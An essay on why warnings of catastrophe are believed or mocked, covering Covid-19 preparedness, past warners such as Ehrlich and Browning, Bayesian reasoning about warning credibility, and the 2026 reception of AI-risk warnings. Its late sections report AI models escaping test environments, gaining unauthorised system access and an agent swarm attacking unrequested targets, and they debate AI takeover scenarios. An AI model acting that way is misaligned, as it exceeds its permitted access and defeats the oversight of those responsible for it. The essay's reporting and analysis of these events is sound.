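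Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some strangers insulted or attacked mask-wearers of Asian descent, though this had more to do with racism and fear of infection than with contempt for caution. On 29 February 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks because they did not protect the public, and added that health workers needed them. Those two claims were hard to reconcile. The shortage was a good reason to ask people not to buy masks, but by saying that masks did not work, Adams made people who wore them look foolish as well as selfish. On 3 April, the CDC reversed its advice and recommended that the public wear face coverings.

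Attitudes to stockpiling also depended on the date. In late February the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Scientific American* that healthy people should gradually buy a few weeks' food, so they could stay at home and leave the shops to others. By 21 March British shelves were empty, and the medical director of the National Health Service in England said panic buyers should be ashamed. Both had a point, and people who laughed at the early shoppers discouraged the early, gradual buying that was useful.

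### How early were the rationalists?

The rationalist community grew up around blogs such as LessWrong, whose readers try to reason better about uncertain questions. Many also worry about AI. Members often cite Covid-19 as proof that they recognise a catastrophe sooner than other people do.

Their best-known warning was "Seeing the Smoke", which the blogger Jacob Falkovich published on 27 February 2020. He took the title from the smoke-filled room experiment and argued that people were ignoring the virus because everyone around them seemed calm. He thought readers who were afraid of looking weird needed someone's permission to prepare, and he advised them to stock up and get ready to stay at home.

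The advice was good but not especially early. Two days before, Nancy Messonnier of the CDC had told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States and might severely disrupt daily life. American share prices had already fallen more than 10% from their peak on 19 February. In mid-February the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had said that a pandemic was likely and could infect 40% to 70% of people. Scott Gottlieb and Luciana Borio, former senior officials of the Food and Drug Administration, had called for urgent action in the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 January.

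Some rationalists acted before Falkovich's essay appeared. They were discussing a possible global disaster online in late January, and Falkovich says several had begun to prepare and cancel gatherings in early February. They were weeks ahead of most journalists and politicians, and about as early as the more alarmed specialists, whose work they were reading. Their achievement was to take those specialists seriously and act, but it is difficult to measure because the members who wrote about their preparations are easier to find than those who did nothing.

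LessWrong members also made mistakes. Popular advice on the site was to stick copper tape on door handles and phones, since the virus dies faster on copper, and many members disinfected their groceries. Surfaces turned out to matter very little. In 2021 the CDC put the chance of infection from touching a contaminated surface at generally less than 1 in 10,000. Health agencies had made the same mistake. Copper tape is cheap, so these precautions did little harm beyond wasted effort.

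In April 2020 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in "A Failure, But Not of Prediction", a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, that journalists and officials had treated a claim without proof as if it were false. He pointed out that even "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, had not seen the pandemic coming. On 20 February a group of them gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed cases a month later, and it had about 250,000. Alexander thought nobody needed to predict the pandemic with confidence, because a 10% chance of one was enough to justify buying food and masks.

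Alexander's argument provides the rule for sensible precautions and explains more than Falkovich's does. A reporter who was told there would probably not be a pandemic could honestly reassure readers, even if they had no fear of ridicule. Falkovich may be right about some people, but his evidence is an experiment on students and his own observations. Nobody seems to have asked a sample of people in February 2020 whether embarrassment had stopped them from preparing.

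### Other reasons governments were slow

On 2 March, scientists advising the British government estimated that an unchecked epidemic could infect four-fifths of the population and kill one in a hundred of those infected, or more than 500,000 people. Reuters reported that Boris Johnson joked the next day that he had not given up handshakes, even on a visit to a hospital with coronavirus patients. On the same day as his joke, his behavioural advisers recommended that the government tell people to stop shaking hands.

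Johnson's joke suggests that he didn't take the danger seriously, but the scientists had also been slow. The Reuters investigation found that for more than two months they had not clearly conveyed their growing fears. Their committees did not study a strict lockdown until mid-March, because many members assumed that Britons wouldn't accept one, according to a summary in Dawn. Their fear of public disobedience was different from a fear of ridicule, but either can keep an option from being considered.

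Britain's plans were also designed for the wrong disease. In their investigation, Grey and MacAskill reported that some scientists thought the existing plan had made them slow to adapt. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found that the government had prepared for an influenza pandemic and had thought mostly about coping with deaths, with too little attention to preventing them. Its second report, in November 2025, called February 2020 a lost month and cited modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. The French senators found that planners in France had also assumed influenza, so they had not expected to need mass testing, which is of little use against it. South Korea and Taiwan, which had recent experience of dangerous coronaviruses, moved much faster.

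Lack of money is another explanation. Experts on health spending describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily after an outbreak and then lose interest. The main federal grant for emergency preparedness in American health departments fell from more than $900 million a year after the anthrax attacks of 2001 to about $675 million in 2020, before allowing for inflation. In 2009 the national stockpile handed out about 85 million N95 masks, equivalent to FFP2, and never fully replaced them. Fineberg's committee proposed a $100 million emergency fund for WHO in 2011, but WHO's member states agreed to create one only in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic. A witness at a French National Assembly hearing in 2020 said that France had been lucky with each previous alarm, because the threat was milder than expected or doctors managed it well, and that everyone had then moved on.

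Both false alarms and successes contribute to this cycle. Politicians can neglect preparedness after a real disaster that ended well, even if nobody mocked the people who warned of it. Voters reward prevention only weakly, which would lead to the same neglect.

Some of the countries that did badly had prepared, at least on paper. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second out of 195 countries for preparedness. Both then had far more deaths than many countries ranked below them. The index measured laboratories, plans and laws, but couldn't measure whether a president or prime minister would use them. In a 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found that preparedness scores did not predict infection rates, but trust did. They estimated that if every country had matched Denmark's level of trust between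 people, the world might have had 40% fewer infections, assuming that trust was the cause.

This finding gives some support to the Council of Europe's worry, since false alarms could do damage by weakening trust long before the next emergency. But trust between strangers mattered more in the study than trust in government, and a wasted order of flu vaccine probably has little effect on whether strangers trust each other.

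Fear of overreacting therefore had some influence, most plausibly on the French stock of FFP2 masks, but it was not the main reason for the failures of 2020. Even without it, plans for the wrong disease, tight budgets and an inability to act on a modest probability would have caused most of the same delays.

### After the pandemic

Once governments did act, many health officials were harassed. Julie Ward and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University found that 57% of the American local health departments they surveyed had been harassed between March 2020 and January 2021. They also counted 222 senior officials who left their posts, more than a third of them amid reports of harassment. By late 2021 at least 26 states had passed laws limiting public health powers. In August 2025 a man who blamed a Covid-19 vaccine for his ill health fired hundreds of shots at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta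 and killed a police officer.

Some of this anger was reasonable. Officials had closed schools and businesses, sometimes for longer than the evidence supported, and people who lost an income or a year of education were entitled to object. Threats against officials and their families were unjustified, and they may well deter capable people from taking the job.

Politics now both helps and hinders pandemic preparation. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, with 124 countries in favour, none against and 11 abstaining. It commits them to better surveillance and fairer access to vaccines, but gives WHO no power to order lockdowns. The countries postponed the hardest question, which is how to share samples of dangerous viruses and the profits from products based on them. The agreement can't open for signature until they adopt an annex on that question.

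The United States took no part in the final talks. President Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. He accused WHO of mishandling Covid-19 and giving in to political pressure from its members. In 2010, WHO had faced nearly the opposite charge, that it had exaggerated a pandemic. WHO, which had relied on the United States for roughly a sixth of its income, cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

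American spending on vaccines for future pandemics has fallen too. In 2025 the health department cancelled a contract worth more than $700 million with Moderna for bird flu vaccines, then ended 22 other projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that manufacturers can adapt fastest to a new virus. The World Bank and WHO estimated in 2022 that poorer countries would need about $10.5 billion a year in extra outside funding to prepare properly. The Pandemic Fund, which donors set up that year to help close the gap, awarded about $885 million across its first two rounds of grants.

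## How often are people who warn of catastrophe right?

Nobody knows how often warnings of catastrophe come true, because nobody has a complete list of them. After a disaster, journalists and investigators look for someone who saw it coming, and they usually find someone. People who warned of disasters that never came are mostly forgotten, unless they were famous. The early Covid-19 warnings are well known partly because a pandemic followed.

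### The warners people remember

In the 1970s Kotoku Wamura, mayor of the Japanese village of Fudai, built a floodgate 51 feet high. It cost more than $30 million in today's money for a village of 3,000 people, and critics thought it was a foolish waste of money, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A visionary mayor saved town in Japan* (2011). In the tsunami of March 2011 the water at the gate rose as high as 66 feet. Some of it came over the gate, but the village lost no homes.

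Other towns on that coast had prepared too. Taro had a double seawall 33 feet high and 1.6 miles long, but it failed to stop the same tsunami, as The Day's *How one Japanese village defied the tsunami* reports. All but one of the region's man-made tsunami defences failed, according to *Imagining Disasters in the Era of Climate Change*. Fudai's was the exception, helped by its position inland and the mountainsides on either side. Some of the failed walls may have led to deaths. A woman quoted in *After the Deluge* lost her mother and her brother's two children, who could have run up a hill behind the house but trusted the seawall. Someone who had heard only about Fudai would greatly overestimate how well seawalls work.

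The economist Raghuram Rajan is an often-cited example from finance. In August 2005, when he was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, he presented a paper at a conference of central bankers. He argued that pay schemes were encouraging financiers to take risks that rarely went wrong but could cause enormous losses when they did. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called the paper's premise "slightly Luddite", but three years later the banking system nearly collapsed.

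Rajan had described much of what went wrong, so he was more than lucky. But in 2005 it was hard to tell him apart from other pessimists. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a blogger who picks shares for a living, makes this point about someone who correctly warned that Citigroup was in trouble. Thousands of equally competent people issue such warnings about companies, and the blogger ignores most of them because the correct ones look too much like the mistaken ones. Some predictions will also be right by chance. If 1,000 commentators each pick one of the next ten years at random for a crash, and one crash comes in that time, about 100 will have named the right year.

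### Three famous failures

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring the battle to feed humanity lost. He wrote that "in the 1970s and 1980s hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" (quoted in The Edgy Optimist's *False Prophets of Doom*). The book sold about three million copies, and he appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times. Famines in those decades killed millions of people, but not hundreds of millions. In *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, Kovarik (2026) mainly credits the Green Revolution, which brought high-yield wheat and rice to poorer countries, for the lower death toll.

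Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who worked on the book with him, later claimed that the world had prevented the famines partly because of warnings like theirs. *Green ground revisited*, a review in Times Higher Education, summed this up as "I am right because I was wrong". Their claim fits the dates poorly, since farmers in India were growing the new wheat before the book came out. Ehrlich had also said he would bet that England would not exist in 2000. His later explanation, that "timing to an ecologist is very very different" from timing to an average person (Econlib, 2015), would mean that no date could have proved him wrong.

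False warnings can harm people as well as waste money. India sterilised more than eight million people in 1976 and 1977, and sometimes required the operation for a ration card. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) points out that Ehrlich had advocated such coercion. India's government had its own reasons, so his share of the blame is uncertain.

Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, gave a 50% chance that a large earthquake would hit the area around New Madrid, Missouri, within a few days of 3 December 1990. He thought the pull of the Moon and Sun would set it off. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) reports that this pull was only 0.6% stronger than at a peak in 1982 that had caused no significant earthquake. Seismologists put the chance of a magnitude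 7 earthquake there in any two-day period at about 1 in 60,000.

Browning also claimed to have predicted the San Francisco earthquake of 1989. David Stewart, who ran a university earthquake centre, believed him and told reporters that "you can't ignore the batting record". A panel of experts found in October 1990 that the claimed record was unsupportable, but many people had already made up their minds. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million on earthquake insurance, and up to 40,000 pupils in the state missed school on 3 December. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or more occurred anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December. Some of the insurance may have been worth buying anyway, because the area had about a 50% chance of an earthquake that size within 15 to 30 years.

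Carl Sagan was a much better scientist than Browning. On 22 January 1991, as oil wells began to burn in Kuwait, he said on television that the smoke would have effects like those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which ruined harvests in Europe and North America. He was especially worried about South Asia, where cooling might stop the monsoon. According to Zimmer (1992), Kuwait was sometimes 20 degrees Fahrenheit colder than normal, but the monsoon came. The smoke was paler than expected and mixed with water, so it stayed lower and probably washed out of the air sooner. British and German teams with more complex simulations had predicted that the area would cool but the monsoon would not be disturbed. Sagan later admitted the mistake in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

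### Towards a fairer count

These three men are no more representative than Wamura and Rajan. A fair count would need a list of warnings recorded before anyone knew the outcomes. Earthquake prediction nearly has one. The American panel that examined Browning's claims had received some 300 predictions since 1977 and dismissed most as having no scientific merit. Spence and colleagues thought a reliable way to predict earthquakes might still be decades away, so presumably only a tiny share of those predictions were correct.

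The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), then checked them against what happened. The experts did little better than simple rules such as assuming that things would stay the same, and those the media consulted most were, if anything, less accurate. His questions were mostly about elections, wars and economies, so the results don't give a success rate for warnings of catastrophe, but they suggest that an expert's fame is a bad reason to believe a warning or a reassurance.

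It can also be hard to judge whether a warning was right. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani 2025) argues against sorting intelligence warnings simply into successes and failures. Richard Clarke, the White House counter-terrorism chief before the attacks of 11 September 2001, says that he and others knew al Qaeda intended to attack but could not say when, where or how. That warning was correct but not specific enough to identify which flights to stop.

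### What one warning is worth

A warning can be worth heeding even if it is probably wrong. Suppose 2% of alleged catastrophes are real, and a warner flags 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 alleged catastrophes, 20 are real, and the warner flags 18 of them. The warner also flags 98 of the 980 false ones. Of the 116 warnings, 18 are right, so a warning raises the probability that a catastrophe is real from 2% to about 16%.

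Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

In this example, the odds of a catastrophe are 2 to 98 before the warning. The warner is nine times as likely to warn when the catastrophe is real as when it is not, so the odds after the warning are 18 to 98. The table changes one input at a time.

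| Share of alleged catastrophes that are real | Real ones flagged | Unreal ones flagged | Probability after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 90% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2% | 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 2% | 100% | 10% | 17% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% |
| 2% | 90% | 50% | 3.5% |

When catastrophes are rare, a perfect hit rate makes a person's warnings only slightly more credible, while a lower false alarm rate makes them much more credible. Stories about people whose warnings came true leave out the false alarm rate. Wamura was right about the tsunami, but to judge his next warning, a villager would also need to know how often he had been wrong.

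Now suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a precaution would prevent half the damage. By the rule for sensible precautions, the precaution is worth up to $100 billion before the warning (0.02 × 0.5 × $10 trillion) and about $780 billion after it. About five times in six, money spent after the warning would prevent nothing. If the warner flagged half of all unreal catastrophes instead of a tenth, the precaution would be worth only about $180 billion after a warning. When the loss is huge, even a poor warner can therefore justify a lot of spending, but a mistake about the false alarm rate can waste hundreds of billions of dollars.

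A second warning from an equally good source would raise the probability from 16% to 62%, but only if the two people had reached their conclusions independently. If one had got the idea from the other's blog, the second warning would add nothing. A warning from someone who warns of everything also adds nothing, because that person flags real and unreal catastrophes equally often. It isn't evidence of safety either, so the probability stays at 2%.

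### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

In *Warnings* (2017), Clarke and Eddy, who had both worked on the National Security Council, try to identify credible warners in advance. They call such people Cassandras, after the Trojan princess in Greek myth who foresaw disasters but could not persuade anyone. They noticed that investigations after a disaster often turned up an expert whom officials had ignored. The historical half of the book covers such cases, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima meltdown, the 2008 financial crisis and Bernard Madoff's fraud.

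This method can show that disasters were often preceded by warnings that people ignored, but not how often ignored warnings come true. Clarke and Eddy acknowledge a "plethora of predictions of doom", most of which people rightly ignore, and they briefly discuss Ehrlich and the year 2000 computer problem. But to learn which traits distinguish true warners from false ones, they would have needed to study the false ones just as closely.

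*Warnings* derives a "Cassandra coefficient" from its cases. Garber's (2017) review describes this as 24 factors that an analyst weighs by judgement, without a formula. Clarke told Big Think that the factors fall under four headings: the warner, the decision makers, the issue and the critics. A promising warner is a proven expert who works from data and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. Other factors include an off-putting personality, an event that has never happened before, and officials who each think the problem is somebody else's job.

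Many of these factors help explain why people ignore a warning, but they don't make it more likely to be true. An off-putting manner may well have hurt some accurate warners, but many cranks are off-putting too. Clarke and Eddy say a high score suggests a warning is both likely to be accurate and at risk of being ignored, but using one score for both can confuse these separate questions. When Bayesian Investor applied the factors to the warnings about Madoff, one of the book's own cases, the warnings came out as a fairly low priority.

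### Would the criteria have rejected the failed warners?

An analyst who applied the criteria and checked Browning's credentials and record would have rejected him. He was not a seismologist. Clarke has said that real Cassandras invite other experts to prove their data wrong, according to MIT News, but Browning never submitted his method to experts for examination. Local emergency officials still took him seriously because they believed he had been right before.

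Ehrlich is harder to score. He was a distinguished biologist who used population figures and felt a duty to speak out, and the catastrophe he predicted was unprecedented in scale. But his research was largely on butterflies, and his forecast depended on how fast farmers could increase their harvests. An analyst could have given him a high or low score, depending on how strictly they judged his expertise. Unlike Cassandra, he wasn't ignored, but that has no bearing on whether he was right.

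Sagan would probably have met these criteria. He and his colleagues were experts on the atmosphere, and they based their forecast on calculations that other scientists could examine. The best reason to doubt the forecast was that equally qualified teams had reached milder conclusions. The criteria can screen out an amateur like Browning, but they are much less reliable at screening out an expert with a bad model, whose warning is likely to be more persuasive.

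The book's second half applies the coefficient to seven possible future disasters. Its candidate on asteroids is David Morrison, who led the Spaceguard Survey. He was an odd choice in 2017 because the search for large asteroids was nearly complete by then. Another chapter covers nuclear winter, the theory behind Sagan's failed forecast about the Kuwait fires. Those fires produced less than 1% of the smoke that scientists expected from a full nuclear war, so they exposed errors in the model without refuting the theory.

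The candidate on artificial intelligence is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who has argued since the early 2000s that an AI much smarter than people could kill everyone. Clarke and Eddy asked in a newspaper-style commentary whether he was "a modern-day Cassandra" but did not say that he was. Yudkowsky told them that such an AI might be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody knew which. He scores well on several factors, including a danger without precedent and a strong sense of responsibility. Whether he was "data driven" is harder to judge, because there was no such AI to collect data on. Bayesian Investor found the account of his views fairly good but noticed an error about other experts. According to the book, nearly all of them expected AI to rapidly improve itself in an "intelligence explosion" within 70 years, but fewer than half did.

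### The argument from past failures

Some critics dismiss AI warnings because so many earlier predictions of doom failed. The science writer Matt Ridley has compiled a long list of them, including global famine, the exhaustion of oil, killer bees and "sex-change fish". In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), Scott Alexander attacked a simpler version of the argument, which says that people were wrong to fear coffee would ruin society, so people who fear AI are wrong too. Alexander replied that people have also feared things that did happen, and asked how anyone could know that AI was more like coffee than like those things.

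His reply works against a single example, because anyone can pick a convenient one. A long list is better evidence if it includes the warnings that came true. Ridley's list is not a fair sample of false alarms. It includes acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer, which were real problems that governments reduced by controlling pollution. It also includes plagues, and he wrote it before Covid-19. Other lists contain jokes. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) revisits a forecast by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who were partly teasing other forecasters when they fitted a curve to population growth and found that it reached infinity on that date, a Friday the 13th.

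The critics' better answer to Alexander is that most people can't judge technical arguments about AI. A clever person can make almost anything sound plausible, so a listener who can't find the flaw may do better to ask how often similar warnings have come true. Alexander made much the same case in an earlier essay, "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", arguing that people who can't tell good arguments from bad are often right to ignore a convincing one.

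This is a good reason to start from a low probability, but listeners still have to choose which warnings count as similar. Readers debating the essay on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suggested that people who argue by analogy should at least use close ones. Coffee is a distant analogy for a machine that can plan and act. Famine forecasts are closer in one respect, since Ehrlich also extended a trend and underestimated how people would respond. A failed warning is also better evidence about the person who gave it than about anyone else. The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) treats his record as a reason to doubt his later warnings, not as proof that they were wrong.

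Reassuring predictions have failed too. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs. In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg uses nuclear chain reactions to show that evidence from known conditions is a poor guide to what can happen once someone changes those conditions, as physicists did with new materials such as plutonium. He thinks people make the same mistake when they infer from current AI's errors that later systems will be harmless.

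### Why no survivor can count extinctions

Survivors who look back at extinction warnings will always find that extinction didn't follow, however real the dangers were. After 100 such warnings, the survivors' record would look the same whether every danger had been imaginary or each had carried a 10% chance of killing everyone.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Some think survivors can learn very little from their own survival, since they could not have observed anything else. Others reply that if each danger had carried a 10% risk, humanity's chance of surviving all 100 would have been about 1 in 38,000, so its survival suggests the dangers were smaller. Either way, the point doesn't help show that a new warning is true.

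Suppose someone concluded from the long record of failed predictions that the chance of extinction from AI over the next century is only 0.1%. That is about 1 in 100,000 a year, or ten times Morrison's rough estimate of a person's annual risk of dying in a large asteroid impact before the search for asteroids began. Congress thought the asteroid risk was large enough to justify that search.

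## How have people who warn about AI catastrophe been received?

For decades, people who warned that AI could cause a catastrophe had little standing and were easy to dismiss as science-fiction fans. By the end of 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were giving these warnings themselves, and critics had begun to call the people who gave them greedy as often as eccentric. The polls suggest that ordinary people never found the idea as ridiculous as many experts and politicians did.

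### The years on the fringe

The mathematician I. J. Good described the central idea in 1965. A machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one, causing an "intelligence explosion". Good thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) calls most such thinking before 2000 extremely speculative.

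Even some people who worried about the end of civilisation were sceptical of predictions about advanced AI. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees placed the futurists Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". He compared their expectations to the Rapture, when some Christians believe Christ will carry the faithful to heaven. Burden and colleagues find his scepticism reasonable, because no formal theory or observations yet supported the idea. Rees didn't dismiss the subject for good, though, and in 2012 he helped found a research centre at Cambridge that studies AI alongside other threats to human survival.

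In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about AI far more capable than any human. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and the extra attention brought more mockery. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI.

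Ng's joke implied that the danger was too distant for anyone to do useful work on it. That was defensible in 2015, when leading systems could label photographs and play Atari games. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later replied that AI researchers were more like people planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. The two men disagreed mainly about whether there would be enough time to prepare once the danger was obvious.

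In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, asked whether people should stop having babies too, since any new human might spread fake news. OpenAI released the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The precaution did little harm, and the warning wasn't about extinction, but critics have cited the episode ever since as proof that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products.

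### Laughter in March, a sober answer in May

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the subject urgent. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Days later, people at a White House briefing laughed when a reporter quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that without an indefinite halt "literally everyone on Earth will die".

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's highest award for work behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When a reporter asked about extinction the next day, the White House press secretary answered seriously that the country had to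 reduce AI's risks.

The signatories' names probably made much of the difference, but the statement was also milder than Yudkowsky's prediction, so comparing the two briefings can't show how much the names mattered. Other AI researchers shared some of the signatories' concern. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers that autumn for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

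### How "doomer" became a political insult

In the 2000s, "doomer" referred to people who expected industrial society to collapse as oil ran out. Around 2023, enthusiasts for faster AI development began using it for anyone who feared an AI catastrophe. The label now covers both people who want to ban superintelligence and people who work at companies trying to build it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further and called the AI risk movement a cult in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023).

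Over the next two years, the political mood turned against people who warned of AI catastrophe. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. He objected on ordinary policy grounds, saying the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". That October David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself.

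### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years working at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and explained why in seven posts on X.

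Coxon wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure of competition, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he didn't call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

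The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, notes that they had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement when he left OpenAI over safety in 2024. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so many fewer people will have read the whole thread.

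Coxon's former colleagues mostly agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

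Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that isn't based on any record of similar events, so it is better evidence of what insiders believe than of the risk itself. Coxon also wrote that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, these executives had been making their public warnings milder than their real opinions to seem respectable.

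### The attacks on Coxon

Critics questioned Coxon's motives within two days. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that the researcher Parker Thayer called the thread the start of a well-funded campaign to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Thayer had found that well-known doomers shared it in the first few minutes. He also noted that two major donors to AI safety groups, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were investors in Anthropic. Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called the affair a "psy op".

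Early sharing could reflect either a planned campaign or a small community whose members follow one another online. But telling 100 million people that Anthropic was irresponsible would be an odd way to begin a campaign to help the company. Some of the other attacks were false. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) he defended Coxon against lies about how long he had worked at Anthropic and an "absurd" claim that he was an entry-level employee.

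A more serious accusation came on 24 September, when the online publication Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources, reported that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients had been booking Coxon's interviews. He had said he was not working with any outside organisation. The conservative site RedState treated the matter as settled in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026). If the report is right, Coxon misled people about having help, which is a good reason to trust his account of himself less, but it doesn't affect what Hubinger and Amodei said. Coxon also didn't obviously profit, since he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026).

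### The call to slow down

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Even Musk responded favourably. The day had begun with Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for changing his mind about how fast to develop AI: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and in one of the summer's incidents a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then agreeing common limits among democratic countries, and finally negotiating with authoritarian ones.

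Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down without asking for anything in return. He told them to stop seeking an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He preferred to let people sue over harmful products. He also told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

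Other attacks on Amodei were personal. In late September, a Trump political adviser circulated a memo in the White House about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donations and careers and has long funded AI safety. The adviser portrayed the movement as a cultish group that had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The memo named Amodei as one of the movement's builders, although he denies being a member.

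By October even politicians who favoured AI wanted the industry's leaders to talk less about catastrophe. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Officials also objected that Amodei had met Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had caused incidents on government websites. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House once its reviews were complete.

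Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further than Amodei. The day after Coxon resigned, Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, as Fortune reported.

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law that would require risk assessments and limit AI that improves itself. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he had delayed training Anthropic's next model. OpenAI's leaders asked for shared limits the same day. In *AI leaders beg*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) described the companies as pleading for restrictions on themselves. Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture.

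### Has anyone explained how AI would kill everyone?

Marcus argues that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, nobody has explained how it would get from there to killing every human being. He says he has never seen a sophisticated attempt, and thinks the best is Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he admires as a call to take AI risk seriously but finds unconvincing on this point.

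Yudkowsky usually replies that a chess amateur can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. The comparison is a useful response to people who demand an exact plan. But it assumes the machine has a grandmaster's advantages, and chess involves no factories, armies or physical experiments. Grandmasters also have a long record of beating amateurs, while AI has no comparable record against humanity. Marcus is therefore right that a confident prediction of extinction needs more support than the analogy provides.

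His objection is much weaker against smaller catastrophes. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave a mechanism and a time frame, so people will be able to check whether he was right.

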